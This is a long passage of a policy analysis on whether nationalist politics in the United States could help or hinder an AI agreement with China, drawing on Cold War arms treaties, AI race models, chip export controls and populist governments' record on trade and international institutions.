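Most senators can't judge for themselves whether an arms treaty is safe, so they look to a colleague who specialises in defence. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than the rest of the Senate. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a dovish president can still get a treaty through by offering one of them a concession, called the "ratification premium", in return for an endorsement. The endorsement is credible even when everyone knows about the concession, because the specialist would have demanded more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

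They compared two agreements with the Soviet Union. Nixon signed the two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I, in 1972, and the Senate approved each by 88 votes to 2. To win over his military chiefs, he promised money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. The hawks had little leverage over Nixon. His aide Alexander Haig noted during the Moscow summit that the Republican right would object but "they have nowhere else to go".

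Carter signed SALT II in June 1979 and had a much harder time winning support for it in the Senate. He had spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. Henry Jackson, a hawkish senator from Carter's own party, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The White House turned to another Democrat, Sam Nunn, whose opinion on defence other senators respected. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. On 12 December Carter announced about 4 percent. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on ratification.

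SALT II's failure doesn't prove that a dove can't get a treaty ratified. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whom Kreps and colleagues cite, concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty had it voted in the second half of August. Since 1945, Democratic presidents haven't had a significantly lower ratification rate than Republicans. But they have had to make bigger concessions, as Barack Obama did when he agreed to modernise the nuclear arsenal to get New START ratified.

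A similar bargain over AI could undo part of what the agreement achieved. The presidents in these cases gave hawks military spending that the treaties didn't cover, and Moscow doesn't seem to have minded. For an AI agreement, hawks might ask for more military AI, which could move the race from commercial laboratories to military ones. They might instead ask for tighter chip bans, and China might then walk away, because export controls are one of its main complaints.

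### Reagan and the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s resembles today's campaign against AI companies in some ways. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people rallied in New York, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. Ronald Reagan opposed the movement, but in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. The Senate approved it in 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

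The timing makes it hard to credit the campaign. Reagan proposed abolishing these missiles in November 1981, before the movement's biggest rally, partly to answer protests in Western Europe, where the American missiles were due to go. The Soviet Union refused and walked out of the talks in 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. A freeze at that point would have kept the American missiles out and left the Soviet ones in place. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, so fear of losing votes to the movement can't explain much of what Reagan did after that.

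The bigger change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and in early 1987 stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The freeze movement may have made Reagan more eager to be seen negotiating, and his language about the Soviet Union softened in January 1984. But the final terms were close to his original offer and far from the movement's demand.

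Reagan's reputation probably mattered more in the Senate, where 98% of Democrats and 91% of Republicans who voted supported the treaty. With the Democrats nearly unanimous, he needed only about 15 Republican votes. A Democratic president might have won those too, by making concessions. Reagan's record protected him from his own side. Conservative activists ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement, but the advertisements had almost no effect.

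Goldfien argues that the usual story is incomplete because the leader on the other side matters too. A hawk who answers to voters is good at winning support for a deal at home, which foreign governments value. A dove is keener to negotiate, and an autocratic dove doesn't need to persuade voters. The best pairing is therefore a hawk in a democracy and a dove in an autocracy, as with Reagan and Gorbachev, or with Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the 1970s.

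On that theory, an AI agreement would need more than a tough American president. It would be easier if Xi were a dove, but few Americans see him as one. In a follow-up survey of 1,455 people in November 2019, Mattes and Weeks found that Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they didn't trust that country to keep the agreement. One exception to the theory is Nixon's dealings with Mao Zedong, who wasn't a dove. They succeeded because both men feared the Soviet Union. If Trump and Xi both feared AI, perhaps that could help them reach an agreement too.

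### The "America First" case for a deal

Several writers have argued that Trump is well placed to make an AI deal with China. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, pointed to his liking for bilateral deals. Earlier presidents quarrelled with China over human rights and the liberal international order, and a president who cares less about these has fewer disputes to settle before negotiating on AI. Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher, proposed terms in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). The two countries would compete freely on commercial AI but agree that nobody would build superintelligence, and Trump could threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the rule. Hausenloy expected hawks such as Senator Ted Cruz to object and advised Trump to ignore them.

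Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, wrote *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* for Townhall's conservative audience while Trump was in Beijing in May 2026. He describes meeting Chinese officials and AI experts who complained about American export controls and then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competing. Beall concludes that the controls gave Trump leverage that Joe Biden lacked at the 2024 Geneva talks. He proposes a "competition floor" below which the two governments would cooperate on only two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control. The United States would otherwise compete as hard as it could and tighten the controls further.

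Much of this is an argument about strength abroad rather than trust at home. Its weakness is that it offers China little. Complaints about export controls show that the controls hurt, but Beall wouldn't relax them in return for an agreement. Beijing would gain only protection from the shared dangers. That might be enough to secure a hotline or an exchange of warnings, but probably not inspections of Chinese data centres.

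Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst and China hawk, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In July 2026, after the Trump administration had kept two powerful models off the market while it assessed them, Harris said on a podcast that a treaty with China would probably have to be "on the table". NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* sets out the reasoning. If the United States holds models back to check them, China can use the delay to catch up, so Washington must either agree limits with Beijing or sabotage China's AI industry by means short of open war.

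That argument connects the nationalists' domestic demands to foreign policy more directly than most nationalists do. Bannon and the other signers of the May letter want the government to vet powerful models before release. The more vetting they get, the more the United States has to lose if China doesn't slow down too. But sabotage is the other way out of Harris's dilemma, and someone who already wants to quarantine China may well prefer it.

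### Was Beijing a Nixon moment?

Wright, a Brookings scholar who worked on Biden's National Security Council, thinks Trump's visit to Beijing was a concession, in which Trump gave up a policy of checking Chinese power for what he believed was a personal bond with Xi. Trump had already approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several large Chinese companies. After the visit, he described an undelivered arms package for Taiwan as a bargaining chip and played down Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. In return, he announced modest deals on aircraft and farm goods. Nixon had gone to China for help against the Soviet Union, and Wright sees no comparable gain for Trump.

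Wright was defending the approach of the administration he had served in, and he gave his verdict before the two governments set up their AI dialogue. But he doesn't dispute that Trump had the political freedom of a hawk. He writes that Republican hawks who would have attacked a Democrat for the same visit were "largely silent" because they feared Trump.

In Cukierman and Tommasi's theory, voters accept a hawk's deal because they believe the hawk wouldn't make a bad one, not because anyone is afraid to object. If Trump now enjoys making deals with Xi for their own sake, voters can learn no more from his signature than from a dove's. When Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018, scholars disagreed about whether he had a hawk's advantage. Mattes and Weeks (2018) expected his tough reputation to give him more political protection at home than Obama or Sanders would have had. Kreps,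 Saunders and Schultz (2018) replied in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* that American politics had become more complicated since Nixon. The talks with Kim collapsed before producing a disarmament treaty that could have tested either view.

Trump's control of his party makes it easier for him to win support for a deal at home, but it also makes it harder for him to use domestic opposition to get better terms abroad. He can't easily tell Xi that Republican hawks would never accept a concession if Xi has just watched them accept several.

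### Hawks outside the White House

The hawk's advantage applies to a hawk who holds executive office, not to a senator, a candidate or a podcast host, whose incentives can be the opposite. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, reports survey evidence that leading politicians gain by behaving as people expect of their party while in Congress, and by defying those expectations as president. Reagan never sat in Congress, but his career followed a similar pattern. As a candidate in 1980 he attacked SALT II as fatally flawed, and as president he signed a more drastic treaty with the Soviet Union.

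Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon are in the position Reagan was in before 1981. Hawley can win attention by demanding that the United States cut its AI industry off from China, and he doesn't have to negotiate with Xi afterwards. If Trump signed a compute agreement, they would have to choose between opposing him and accepting it. Most Republican hawks stayed silent after Trump's visit to Beijing, but that visit didn't put foreign inspectors in American data centres, as a compute agreement might.

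Even if nationalists accepted an agreement from Trump, they might not accept it from his successor. His term ends in January 2029, and limits on AI would have to last well beyond that to be much use. A Democratic president who inherited them would have to defend them without a hawk's reputation, and Republicans would no longer have a reason to keep quiet.

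## Does resistance at home slow the race or speed it up?

Nationalist opponents of AI companies mostly want measures that would take effect inside the United States, without China's consent. Restraint there could prevent a disaster if it made the leading laboratories more careful. But it could also let a Chinese laboratory that takes fewer precautions get ahead. The outcome depends heavily on how much each side minds losing to the other.

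### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so skimping on safety is the main way to win.

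A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe success as much as a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which is half the time, so it loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e), capped at 1, and at that point neither team gains by changing its safety level.

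With μ = 0.8 and e = 0.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If e rises to 1, both choose 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

Suppose that e = 1 and a domestic law holds one team at s = 1. The rival can then win without cutting its precautions as far as before. Its best choice is s ≈ 0.79, which gives it about a 73% chance of winning. A disaster now requires the rival to win and its precautions to fail. The law therefore cuts the risk by three quarters, to about 15% (0.73 × 0.21), without any treaty.

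The restrained team is also better off than in an open race, with an expected payoff of 0.27 instead of 0.20. But if it dropped its restraint while the rival stayed at 0.79, it could get 0.43. The rival would then respond, and both would slide back towards 0.4. The same calculation at the lower level of enmity gives a very different temptation:

| Two teams, μ = 0.8 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
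| Open race: safety level of each team | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Open race: risk of disaster | 20% | 60% |
| One team held at 1: rival's best reply | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| One team held at 1: rival's chance of winning | 55% | 73% |
| One team held at 1: risk of disaster | 2% | 15% |
| Restrained team's gain from dropping its restraint, if the rival doesn't react | under 0.01 | 0.16 |

Hostility to AI companies can lower the risk if it leads to laws that make them more careful, but hostility to the rival country raises it. A movement that feels both will struggle to sustain its own restraint, because the more its supporters fear a Chinese victory, the more they stand to gain by repealing the law they fought for. The rival's hostility matters too, because it determines how careful the rival is in response. If American hostility makes China more afraid of losing, it raises the risk even while the American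 law stays in force.

Adding teams makes the race riskier. With n teams the formula becomes s = μ/(en), so five teams with e = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.16, and the risk would be 84%. American companies are racing one another as well as China, and a law that binds them all would relieve the pressure they put on one another, whatever China did.

Surprisingly, adding knowledge also raises the risk. At e = 1, the risk rises from 60% to 73% if each team knows its own capabilities, whether or not it also knows the other's. At e = 0.5, it rises from 20% to 64% if each team knows only its own capabilities, and to 49% if each knows both. Real laboratories test their models constantly and study their competitors' releases, so the risk figures for teams without this knowledge are probably too low.

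### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and his colleagues use a single number, e, to set how bad losing the race is compared with an AI disaster. At e = 1 the two are equally bad, but someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would hardly agree with that, however much they feared China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures the two fears separately. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, but anyone can check the algebra.

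In their model, two states either pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from that catastrophe is C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage is W, which reaches 1 when the winner takes everything. When W is 1 and the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

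Enmity still makes a pause harder here, but enough fear of the technology can outweigh it. Nationalist opponents make a pause easier when they persuade people that AI might escape control, which raises C, and harder when they persuade people that a Chinese lead would mean subjugation, which raises W.

Neither model includes time, since the teams choose once and can't react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) follows a leader and a follower month by month, using numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. If that is right, an American pause would provide about twice as much time as the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated.

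Gan also finds that careful domestic rules can backfire. A monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader safer but raises the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period don't give the follower the same chance. The inputs describe one scenario and aren't estimates of what China can do, but the result qualifies the 15% figure because it shows that the timing of domestic restraint can matter as much as its strictness.

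All three models also treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that a governing party facing elections may prefer short-term choices that are bad for the country. Companies have their own interests too, and they can invoke the foreign rival to defeat laws that would restrain them.

### The race as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and complained in the same submission about state AI laws. Google asked for federal law to override state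 rules on frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, but three years later he promised to rein in development himself.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the sacrifice rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty. The third is that speed brings security, but deregulated AI would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone.

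The last point is the most convincing. The claim about innovation relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, which may not apply to a law that bans large training runs. Cruz could use the figures behind the claim about short-lived leads to argue against a pause. If China can close a gap in months, the United States gains little by racing, but it could also lose its lead in months if it paused.

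Officials in Beijing reason similarly. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of unprecedented risks. In 2023 China's regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release, but kept security assessments and censorship rules. Abiri admits that the evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial, because China debates policy in private. But China's ambassador to the United Nations has publicly accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology. American politicians who call for cutting China off make that accusation easier to believe.

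Populists have beaten the race argument at least once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said the United States would otherwise lose to China. Steve Bannon campaigned against it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The victory was incomplete, because in December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

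Some of their answers to the argument would hold up better than others. Michael Toscano rejects the idea that fear of China should decide how Americans live, so a new Chinese model wouldn't undermine his position. Brendan Steinhauser would remove the fear by getting China to accept verified limits. Bannon accepts that a Chinese lead would be intolerable and wants to prevent it with a quarantine, so his answer depends on the quarantine working. Each time a Chinese laboratory released a strong model despite it, the companies could still argue that the United States can't risk slowing down.

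### The chip controls

The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for years before Bannon called for a quarantine. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them over the next two years. The Trump administration has been less consistent. It abandoned Biden's plan for a worldwide licensing system in May 2025 and later agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, but it closed a large gap in the controls in November 2026.

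The gap was remote access, which let Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia chips rent them in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres linked by a network count together. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying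 American companies.

The Commerce Department issued the rule shortly before Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. The Treasury led Trump's trade talks with China in 2025, so the officials who could use the controls in bargaining may now be more involved in setting them.

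### Do the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

American controls seem to be slowing Chinese AI developers, though they aren't the only cause. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American measures against distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

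The Moonshot figure is a forecast from anonymous sources, made when the rule had been in force for only a week. The effect of distillation is better established, but OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for that crackdown. Those two companies, which nationalists accuse of disloyalty, may have slowed China more in late 2026 than the government's newest restriction did.

A slower rival would make American restraint safer. In Gan's scenario, a follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that halted, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. On those numbers, keeping China short of chips gives the United States more than seven extra months to pause without losing its lead. This is the strongest argument for Bannon's pairing of a quarantine with regulation at home.

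### Do they make China self-sufficient?

The controls have also helped China's chipmakers win their home market. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of China's AI chip market before the controls. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), the research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025, with Huawei roughly level. Bernstein predicted 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. By the time Trump allowed sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

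Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he has an interest in presenting the controls as a failure. Market shares can also mislead, because if Washington stops Nvidia from selling, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips than before. In June 2026, demand in China still exceeded supply, and people were smuggling in Nvidia chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that a month later Chinese suppliers had passed half the market, while Nvidia remained ahead in training frontier models. So China is becoming self-sufficient first in the chips that matter less for frontier risks.

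Chinese developers have also learned to do more with less hardware. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls. They also measured how often developers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, the rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing suggests a response to the controls but can't prove one, because China was promoting open-source software long before 2022.

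If the controls do push China towards open models and methods that need fewer chips, they make frontier risks harder to contain. Nobody can recall a published model, and small clusters are harder for inspectors to find than large ones.

### Leverage or lost trust?

Mark Beall argued that the controls gave Trump something to bargain with. They did, but that bargaining power shrinks as China's own chips improve. Beijing's cool response to the H200 suggests that China already values access to American chips less than it once did. Nvidia's lead in frontier training meant Washington still had something worth trading in late 2026.

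A wide lead would also reduce the monitoring an agreement needs. In Gan's scenario, deterring a follower that matched the leader's computing power would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the leader would have much less time to respond to cheating.

The same lead makes the weaker side less willing to join. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large American lead gives the United States an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. With that lead, the United States would pause regardless of what China did once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as victory was good. China would pause only once catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad, even if it were sure that the United States would pause too. If the two countries were level, China's threshold with the same assurance would be 1.6. A laggard has little to lose by gambling, so China would probably want something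 in return for accepting permanent second place. Chips are the obvious offer, but a quarantine rules them out.

Decoupling affects verification too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls depend on knowing who is using a chip after its sale but provide no way to find out. The November rule partly fills this gap, because data centres will need to know where their customers are based and how much computing power they use. A compute agreement would need the same information. But plans to track new chips rely on TSMC's records, which do not cover the processors Huawei has made in China. As Huawei's share grows, an agreement would depend more on inspectors inside China and on Beijing's willingness to admit them.

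Nationalists have more influence over whether the United States can relax its controls than over whether it has them. Trump can loosen a Commerce Department rule in exchange for inspections, and he has already loosened others in exchange for less. If Congress passed Josh Hawley's decoupling bill, Trump would need congressional approval to do so.

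## What have populist governments done with trade and climate agreements?

Nationalists' record on trade and climate agreements covers many countries and includes nearly six years of Trump in office. They have no such record on frontier AI, because nobody has yet had to keep an agreement on it.

Populist governments have cooperated with other countries more than their politics would suggest. An international agreement usually gives some decisions to a foreign body, which is awkward for a politician who claims that only the people should decide. Populist voters may ignore that body's warnings because they see its experts as part of the elite. Nationalists also worry that foreigners will gain more from the deal.

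### Many threats, few exits

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. About a fifth were suspensions by the organisation, and the rest were voluntary withdrawals, which happened three or four times a year worldwide and haven't become more frequent. Populism and nationalism contributed to some withdrawals but weren't consistent causes. States tended to withdraw when their aims had diverged from those of other members or when they were losing power, and they usually did it to bargain. By some counts, states didn't carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later rejoined.

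States were also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. That is mildly encouraging for a strict AI agreement, but governments that fear enforcement can refuse to join. A count of exits also omits any agreement that a populist government prevented, and it treats leaving the International Lead and Zinc Study Group the same as leaving the World Health Organization.

Populists seem to dislike the existing international order more than other leaders do. Destradi and Vüllers (2024), in *Populism and the liberal international order*, found support for this in countries' votes at the UN General Assembly. But populists usually act on this dislike without leaving international institutions. *Beyond Exit* (2024) compared Viktor Orbán's Hungary with the first Trump administration and found that both often criticised institutions, obstructed them and extorted concessions from them,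 but rarely left.

Threatening to leave an agreement sometimes wins better terms. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what countries pay each other to deliver foreign mail. The United States won lower costs, particularly compared with China, and stayed. A president could treat an AI agreement the same way, for instance by threatening to suspend inspections unless China bought more soybeans.

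Trump's second term fits the pattern less well. Pasquettaz's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* contrasts him with Giorgia Meloni, who attacked the European Union while in opposition but spoke of partnership once in office. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those are among the 66.

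The administration has also stayed in the institutions where it has the most power. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated in April 2025 that the United States would remain in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and said that "America First does not mean America alone". The United States has enough votes in both institutions to block the biggest decisions by itself. The veto in the draft by Scher and colleagues might keep a nationalist president in an AI agreement for the same reason.

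### Quiet cooperation and missing data

Populists often work in private with institutions they attack in public. Allison Carnegie, Richard Clark and Ayse Kaya studied about 55,000 confidential statements that countries' representatives filed for IMF executive board meetings between 1987 and 2017. They report in *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations*, their summary on the JOP blog, that countries under populist leaders filed about 80% more statements than others, and that the tone was just as positive. Silvio Berlusconi's Italy filed 202 in 2010, more than any other country that year. But populists were less likely to take part in the IMF's lending programmes, which voters can see.

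Carnegie and Clark have since written a book on how international organisations respond to populism. According to a review by Louis (2026), in *Le populisme à l'assaut de la gouvernance mondiale*, they found that the leaders who attack the IMF most fiercely are also the keenest to stay in it. They suggest that the IMF should deal with such leaders discreetly, so that the leaders don't lose face at home. American and Chinese officials could also exchange warnings about AI incidents discreetly. Inspections would be much harder to keep quiet, because people would notice Chinese officials visiting a data centre in Texas.

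Other populists cooperate openly, as long as leaders stay in charge. *Together for 'the People'* (Söderbaum and Spandler, 2021) summarises a book the two wrote with Agnese Pacciardi about Orbán, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines. Chávez founded several regional organisations, and Orbán worked with neighbouring governments against what he called a corrupt elite in Brussels. Populists of this kind like summits and symbolic gestures, choose the subjects that suit them, and dislike bodies that can make decisions independently. The evidence is thin because, as an account for Security Praxis explains, it consists of speeches by three leaders. But the pattern fits Trump's dealings with Xi rather well. Such a leader would welcome a summit that announces a hotline, but not a technical body that counts American chips.

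That body would also depend on governments for much of its information. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Global Governance under Populism*, examined 252 health, energy and environmental statistics in the World Bank's main database for 1990 to 2018. They compared each country with itself over time, controlling for wealth, democracy and whether the leader was on the left or right. When a populist took office, three or four more statistics went missing each year. The effect appeared in figures that came directly from governments, but not in outsiders' estimates or in economic data. It remained after they controlled for nationalism, and reporting tended to recover within three years of the populist leaving office.

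Carnegie and colleagues then compared developed countries' reports of their greenhouse gas emissions with independent estimates. The gap between the two was about 25% wider under populist governments, but the reports didn't consistently err in one direction. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably underreport its emissions. They therefore attribute the wider gap to lost expertise, since populists often cut the budgets of scientific agencies or dismiss their staff.

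Three or four missing figures out of 252 is a small effect, and a study of this kind can't rule out other causes. The effect could still matter for AI, which the paper mentions as a field where populism may threaten cooperation. An agency that had lost its specialists might make honest mistakes in its register of AI chips, and a suspicious rival could easily take them for cheating.

Populist governments differ from one another, and the same government may be defiant one month and cooperative the next. Meibauer (2025), in *Neoclassical realist theory of populist foreign policy*, argues that their conduct depends mainly on how much freedom their international situation allows. A government that faces serious threats or depends heavily on other countries has to compromise, whatever it says at home. Domestic factors also matter, because a leader who believes strongly in populist ideas and has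 removed the checks on executive power can defy outside pressure for longer. This is a proposed theory, not a tested result, but it helps explain why Trump could leave agreements that weaker populists only complained about.

### Trade: one exit, one blockade and one new deal

On his first working day as president, in January 2017, Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Barack Obama had signed with 11 other countries but Congress hadn't approved. China wasn't a member, and Obama had argued that the agreement would let the United States, instead of China, write the rules of Asian trade. Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, called the withdrawal "one of the most pivotal moments in modern American history". Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton had also opposed the agreement, so it might have failed anyway.

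The other 11 countries in the Trans-Pacific Partnership went ahead without the United States. They suspended 22 provisions, most of which American negotiators had wanted, and their version took effect at the end of 2018. In 2021 China applied to join the group, which American nationalists had abandoned even though it was meant to limit China's influence. Today's chip controls also depend on allies, so a nationalist who resents commitments to them can weaken those controls as well as a treaty.

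Trump kept the United States in the World Trade Organization (WTO) but disabled its appeals court, the Appellate Body. Every WTO member must agree to each appointment to the body, and from 2017 the United States blocked them all. The body needs three members to hear a case, so it could no longer hear new appeals after two of its last three members finished their terms in December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

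Non-populist governments also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. The Obama administration blocked one member's reappointment in 2016, and Joe Biden continued Donald Trump's blockade. The European Union, China, Canada and others set up a substitute for appeals among themselves. But the blockade showed how one government can stop enforcement without leaving an agreement or openly breaking its rules. If Washington and Beijing both had to approve every inspector under a compute agreement, either could stop enforcement by rejecting candidates.

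#### From NAFTA to the USMCA

The strongest case for nationalist pressure is the replacement of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had linked the United States, Canada and Mexico since 1994. Trump called NAFTA a terrible deal and repeatedly threatened to leave, but instead he negotiated the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020.

The USMCA kept much of NAFTA but set stricter rules for cars. To cross the borders tariff-free, a car had to get 75% of its value from North America, up from 62.5%. At least 40% of its value, or 45% for a light truck, had to come from workers earning at least $16 an hour, which few Mexican factories paid. American dairy farmers got slightly more access to the Canadian market. If one member made a free trade agreement with a "non-market" country, which in practice meant China, the other two could end the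 USMCA and replace it with a deal between themselves.

Democrats won control of the House of Representatives in 2018 and held out for better enforcement of workers' rights. They obtained a procedure that lets the United States complain about an individual Mexican factory that stops its workers from organising. If Mexico doesn't settle the complaint, a panel of experts can examine the case and ask to visit the factory, and the United States can then penalise the factory's exports. Democrats also removed a guarantee of ten years' market protection for makers of certain expensive drugs. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had opposed NAFTA but supported the new agreement.

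The Senate approved the USMCA in January 2020 by 89 votes to 10, compared with 61 to 38 for NAFTA in 1993. Nine of the ten opponents, including Bernie Sanders, caucused with the Democrats. Several of them complained that the agreement ignored climate change.

Some of this looks like the hawk's advantage applied to trade, since critics of free trade could more easily accept a deal from a president who shared their complaints. But Democrats and unions had also won changes to the text, and Trump had made the alternative to a new deal look worse. Many business groups would have been content with the old NAFTA but backed its replacement because they feared ending up with neither. Trump had widened what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home.

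Anger at AI companies could work similarly if a president used it to threaten them with something harsher than an international limit. Companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI might then prefer a deal with China to a ban at home. Sanders's bill could serve as that threat, but only if Congress took it seriously.

The factory visits are the closest trade parallel to AI inspections. Mexico had refused to let American inspectors into its factories, so the agreement gives that job to independent panels. In December 2019, Mexico's negotiator discovered that the US bill implementing the agreement provided for up to five labour officials at the US embassy in Mexico. He flew to Washington to object, and the US trade representative assured him in writing that they would not be inspectors. The procedure hardly applies to the United States, where it covers only workplaces already under an enforced order from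 the federal labour board.

Mexico accepted the USMCA's lopsided arrangement for factory inspections because it sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States. China has no such dependence and would surely demand equal access. So the USMCA shows that American nationalists support inspecting factories in other countries, but not that they would accept inspectors at home.

#### What happened after the signing

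Trump began breaking with the agreement in August 2020, five weeks after it took effect, when he announced a tariff on Canadian aluminium. He dropped it the following month. In letters accompanying the deal, the United States had promised that any national-security tariff on cars would exempt 2.6 million vehicles a year each from Canada and Mexico. When Trump imposed such a tariff in April 2025, he instead exempted only the value of American parts in cars that met the USMCA's rules.

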